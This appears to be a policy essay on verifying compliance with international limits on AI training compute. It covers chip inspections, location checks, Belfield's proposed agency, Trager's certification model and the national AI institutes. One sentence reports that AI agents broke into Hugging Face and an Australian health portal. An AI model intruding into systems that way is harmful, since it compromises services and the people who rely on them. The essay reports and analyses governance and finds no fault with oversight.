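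A fast training run is easier to detect than a slow one, but it ends sooner. An inspector who came once a year could miss it, while a slow run would still be under way at the next visit. An agency would need continuous monitoring of the largest sites and a reliable register of chips to stop anyone from secretly building smaller clusters.

A cheat who trains a model slowly also falls behind. The researchers behind MIRI's proposed treaty assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If so, the same result would take a ninth as much compute after two years, and the 4,000 chips could produce it in about 80 days. Their owner could do just as well by waiting, and there would be no training run to detect until the last few months, so the agency would have to find the cluster itself.

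Random checks could be quite effective inside a declared data centre. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and 4,000 of them are working on a secret run. An inspector who picks 75 chips at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 4,000. If the run uses 32,000 chips, eight picks give about the same chance. But the checks only help if the inspector can tell what a chip has been doing, and they don't help with buildings the state never declared, which was also a problem for inspectors in Iraq.

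A developer could also split a training run among several cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an open model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory have disguised the work as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Providers would struggle to notice this unless they shared information about their customers. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. The case for inspecting a few huge sites depends a good deal on whether this method can scale with frontier models, which researchers don't yet know.

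### What inspectors can verify now

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI hardware and rated how close each is to working. These are the ones that matter most to an inspector:

| Question | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips at the declared site? | Physical inspection | Available now |
| Does a site use power like a large AI cluster? | Meters, infrared images | Available now, but imprecise |
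| How much cloud computing does a customer use? | Providers' billing records | Available now |
| Who has owned each chip? | Chip registry | Near term |
| Where is a chip? | Timed signals | Near term |
| How many operations has a chip done? | Tamper-resistant counter on the chip | Needs research |
| Did a developer train a model as declared? | Training records that an inspector can replay | Needs research |
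| Have several governments approved a run? | Chips that require all their signatures | Speculative |

The timed signals limit how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. If a server in Frankfurt gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of Frankfurt and can't be in Beijing. Such a system would need several dozen servers and, by one estimate, would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

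An agency could soon know a good deal about where declared chips are, but not much about what they compute. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. The H100 can also produce a signed statement about the software it is running. In the implementations that Ansari reviewed, this didn't yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run.

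Inspectors can also use software to guess from a cluster's power and network use whether it is training AI. In one set of tests, the software was right 95% of the time. Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 large computing jobs, ten of which are secret training runs, and the software errs 5% of the time in each direction. It would catch nine or ten of the secret runs and raise about 50 false alarms. Those results would still help the agency choose where to send people. But the cluster owners in the tests weren't hiding anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who are.

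No outside body independently checks the training compute figures that developers report in the EU, the US or the UK. A treaty with a compute limit would start from those figures.

Ansari estimates that the missing tools will take six to eight years or more, drawing on an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the hardware and another four years for it to spread. Counting from the study's publication in April 2026, that means 2032 to 2034 at the earliest. Governments can demand special features in chips only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all the advanced ones. In Ansari's rougher estimate, that period could end as early as 2032 or last until about 2036. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further along than they admit.

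Tampering with the hardware should leave evidence, but it doesn't have to be impossible. Ansari recommends this standard, which the IAEA applies to its seals. A government with a good laboratory could open a chip and alter it, but altering thousands without leaving signs would be extremely difficult. A back door built into a whole production line would be more dangerous, because every chip would have it and none would look unusual.

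### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield's International AI Agency would have two jobs, like the IAEA. It would set and check safety standards for frontier AI, and it would help countries gain access to the technology. Help with access would give governments a reason to join, because an agency that only inspects would offer most of them very little.

The agency would gain its powers gradually. National AI institutes would first test models and agree on methods, and summits would turn these into common standards. The agency could then check whether companies had published what they promised and whether outside testers' findings matched. Next it would try remote monitoring of chips, and finally inspections. Belfield would confine inspections to the largest data centres and perhaps to randomly chosen racks. Inspectors would check only that nobody had interfered with the monitoring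 equipment, so they wouldn't need to see the model.

Companies will care about that restriction. In the 1990s, American drug makers lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. An AI developer has even more to lose, because anyone who stole a model's weights would have the whole product.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to accept all this. It borrows from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which parties may not export nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Members would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state couldn't stock up and then drop its promises. The agreement would need active support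 from only a handful of places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield and others estimate that it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

The exporters would first build a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the chip maker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then record who was responsible for each chip at every stage, so that if one turned up in the wrong country, the last recorded holder would have to explain. Chips made later could have built-in location checks, or even stop working without a regularly renewed licence. The licence requirement would give the licensing authority a power that the IAEA has never had, since the IAEA can't switch off a country's reactors. Many importing states would probably refuse to buy chips on those terms.

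Belfield expects the agency to start among American allies, without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger about chip controls and fears of espionage. Inspecting countries that mostly trust each other would have some value as practice, and if Washington agreed, it would put inspectors into American data centres, where most of the compute is. But the agency couldn't tell an American president whether a Chinese developer had started a dangerous training run, and without that information a president would be unlikely to accept limits at home.

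Other states may see the arrangement as a cartel. Belfield acknowledges that, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would divide the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not, and that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it. Belfield replies that export controls already divide the world, and that the agreement would at least offer excluded states, including China, a way to regain access.

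### Certifying governments instead of inspecting companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive body in 2023. Their International AI Organization would assess whether each state has adequate rules for AI and enforces them, while the state's own regulator would oversee the companies. It would be closer to the Financial Action Task Force, or to the UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation. The aviation agency examines how well governments supervise their airlines rather than inspecting every aircraft.

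Certified states would enforce the certificate through trade. They would refuse imports whose production involved AI from an uncertified state, and could refuse to sell that state specialised chips. A state might have to apply both rules to keep its certificate, so the pressure on uncertified states would grow with each new member.

If a country has an excellent law on frontier AI but its regulator lets a national champion skip the required tests, Belfield's inspectors might catch the company at its data centre. Trager's assessors would read the law, interview the regulator and review its past decisions, and they could easily miss one secret training run. But they wouldn't need access to anyone's chips or weights, and they could start without waiting for hardware that doesn't exist yet. A certifying body could also be much smaller than the IAEA, as the Financial Action Task Force is.

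The two designs overlap. Belfield's agency would also certify national regulation, and Belfield describes the difference between checking states and checking projects as a spectrum. A body that began by certifying regulation could add inspections for the few countries with frontier developers. Certification may be enough among governments that already trust each other's regulators, but the United States and China lack that trust and would want inspectors.

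### Objections to the nuclear comparison

The most common objection is that software spreads more easily than plutonium. A nuclear weapon requires special materials, and inspectors can find minute traces of them. Afina and Lewis argue that AI is essentially software with countless uses, so safeguards like the IAEA's would not work, especially as more developers publish their models. A *Foreign Affairs* essay made a similar point in September 2026, according to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*. The essay argued that people can copy, transfer and adapt a model, and that private companies develop most of the technology, whereas governments built the bomb.

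Belfield replies that although a trained model may be intangible, training it is a physical process. If 2024 trends continue, a frontier run in 2030 would use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which no one could hide. This is a good answer for training at that scale, but it doesn't cover a model that someone has already published or stolen. It also depends on dangerous abilities continuing to require enormous runs. The modest training compute reported for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is a reason to doubt that they will.

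Critics also doubt that governments agree on the danger. Governments founded the IAEA after Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do, but in 2023 Afina and Lewis found no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a comparable catastrophe. They worried that fears of one distracted from harms already under way, particularly to minorities and people in poorer countries. They preferred an international panel to collect evidence and a regulator, like the US Food and Drug Administration, that would let products onto the market in stages.

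Belfield accepts that scientists disagree but points out that the main governments already treat frontier AI as a possible national security threat, and that tests of new models will provide better evidence. Since then, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal, which makes the danger less hypothetical. The *Foreign Affairs* essay still argues that such incidents are unlikely to sustain political pressure for long, because they have done no large-scale damage and seem remote from most people's lives.

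The IAEA's inspection system took decades to develop. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The standard agreement that underlies today's inspections dates from the early 1970s, well over a decade after the agency's founding, and the Additional Protocol came only in 1997. Belfield treats this history as a reason to begin with modest steps. That may be realistic, but such slow progress is a concern for a technology whose leading models change several times a year.

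Belfield defends the IAEA against the charge that it has failed, saying that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting cheats. Iran's missing uranium has weakened that defence since 2024, although inspectors did find the problems in both Iran and North Korea. An AI agency that detected breaches as well as the IAEA does but was no better at stopping them would be a large improvement on the codes, because under the codes outsiders often don't learn of a breach.

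*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them use it as a warning. In 1946, for example, the United States offered under the Baruch Plan to hand over its nuclear weapons to an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. On one historical reading, it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. An American-led agency that kept China short of chips would face the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan.

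In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, the nuclear policy researchers LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than governing it internationally. Domestic governance would also help an international agency, which could check compliance with national rules only once those rules existed.

### The institution proposed in September 2026

The September Call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, brought the idea into official diplomacy. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to take up the proposal, according to WAM (2026).

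Comparing the Call to the IAEA overstates what the Call proposes. It does not mention inspectors, and "enable verification" could mean anything from visiting data centres to publishing a handbook on how to test a model. Calling states together is roughly what the IAEA's board does when it meets about Iran, but the board can also apply a legal agreement and find that a state has breached it. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said that the Call has no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*).

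The trigger also differs, because the Call refers to capability, which nobody can determine by counting chips. To find out whether a model had crossed a threshold, the institution would need specialists with access to the model, preferably before release. It would need far more testers than accountants, and most of the people who can test models for governments are in the national AI institutes.

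### What the AI institutes can do without inspectors

At the Seoul summit in 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of these institutes. Belfield lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) credits the United States with promoting the network and working with others on joint tests of frontier models.

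The institutes can agree on how to run a test, so that results from Tokyo and London are comparable. They can divide the work, with one studying biological risks and another studying how to interpret what happens inside a model. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to test at least one publicly accessible model together and to consider exchanging staff. A developer benefits if one set of tests satisfies several governments.

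The institutes can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. If a Chinese company publishes one, the British institute can download it the same day and try to remove its safeguards, without a treaty or a visit to China. This testing comes too late to stop the release, but the institute can warn hospitals, banks and cloud companies about the risks they may face.

National institutes depend on developers for access to closed models. Britain's institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies and has no legal right to insist. The delay that the White House requested in September 2026 showed how easily another government can interfere with that access. Such an institute can't find out about a model used only in-house unless the company tells it, and it has no way to look for an undeclared training run.

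Even so, the institutes could work out much of what an agency would later need. If they agreed on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and their governments wrote those steps into national rules, they would have a common standard much like the IAEA's early safeguards. Belfield also suggests a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, which could check between meetings whether companies had kept their promises. It would need a few staff and a budget, but would not require governments to open data centres to outsiders.
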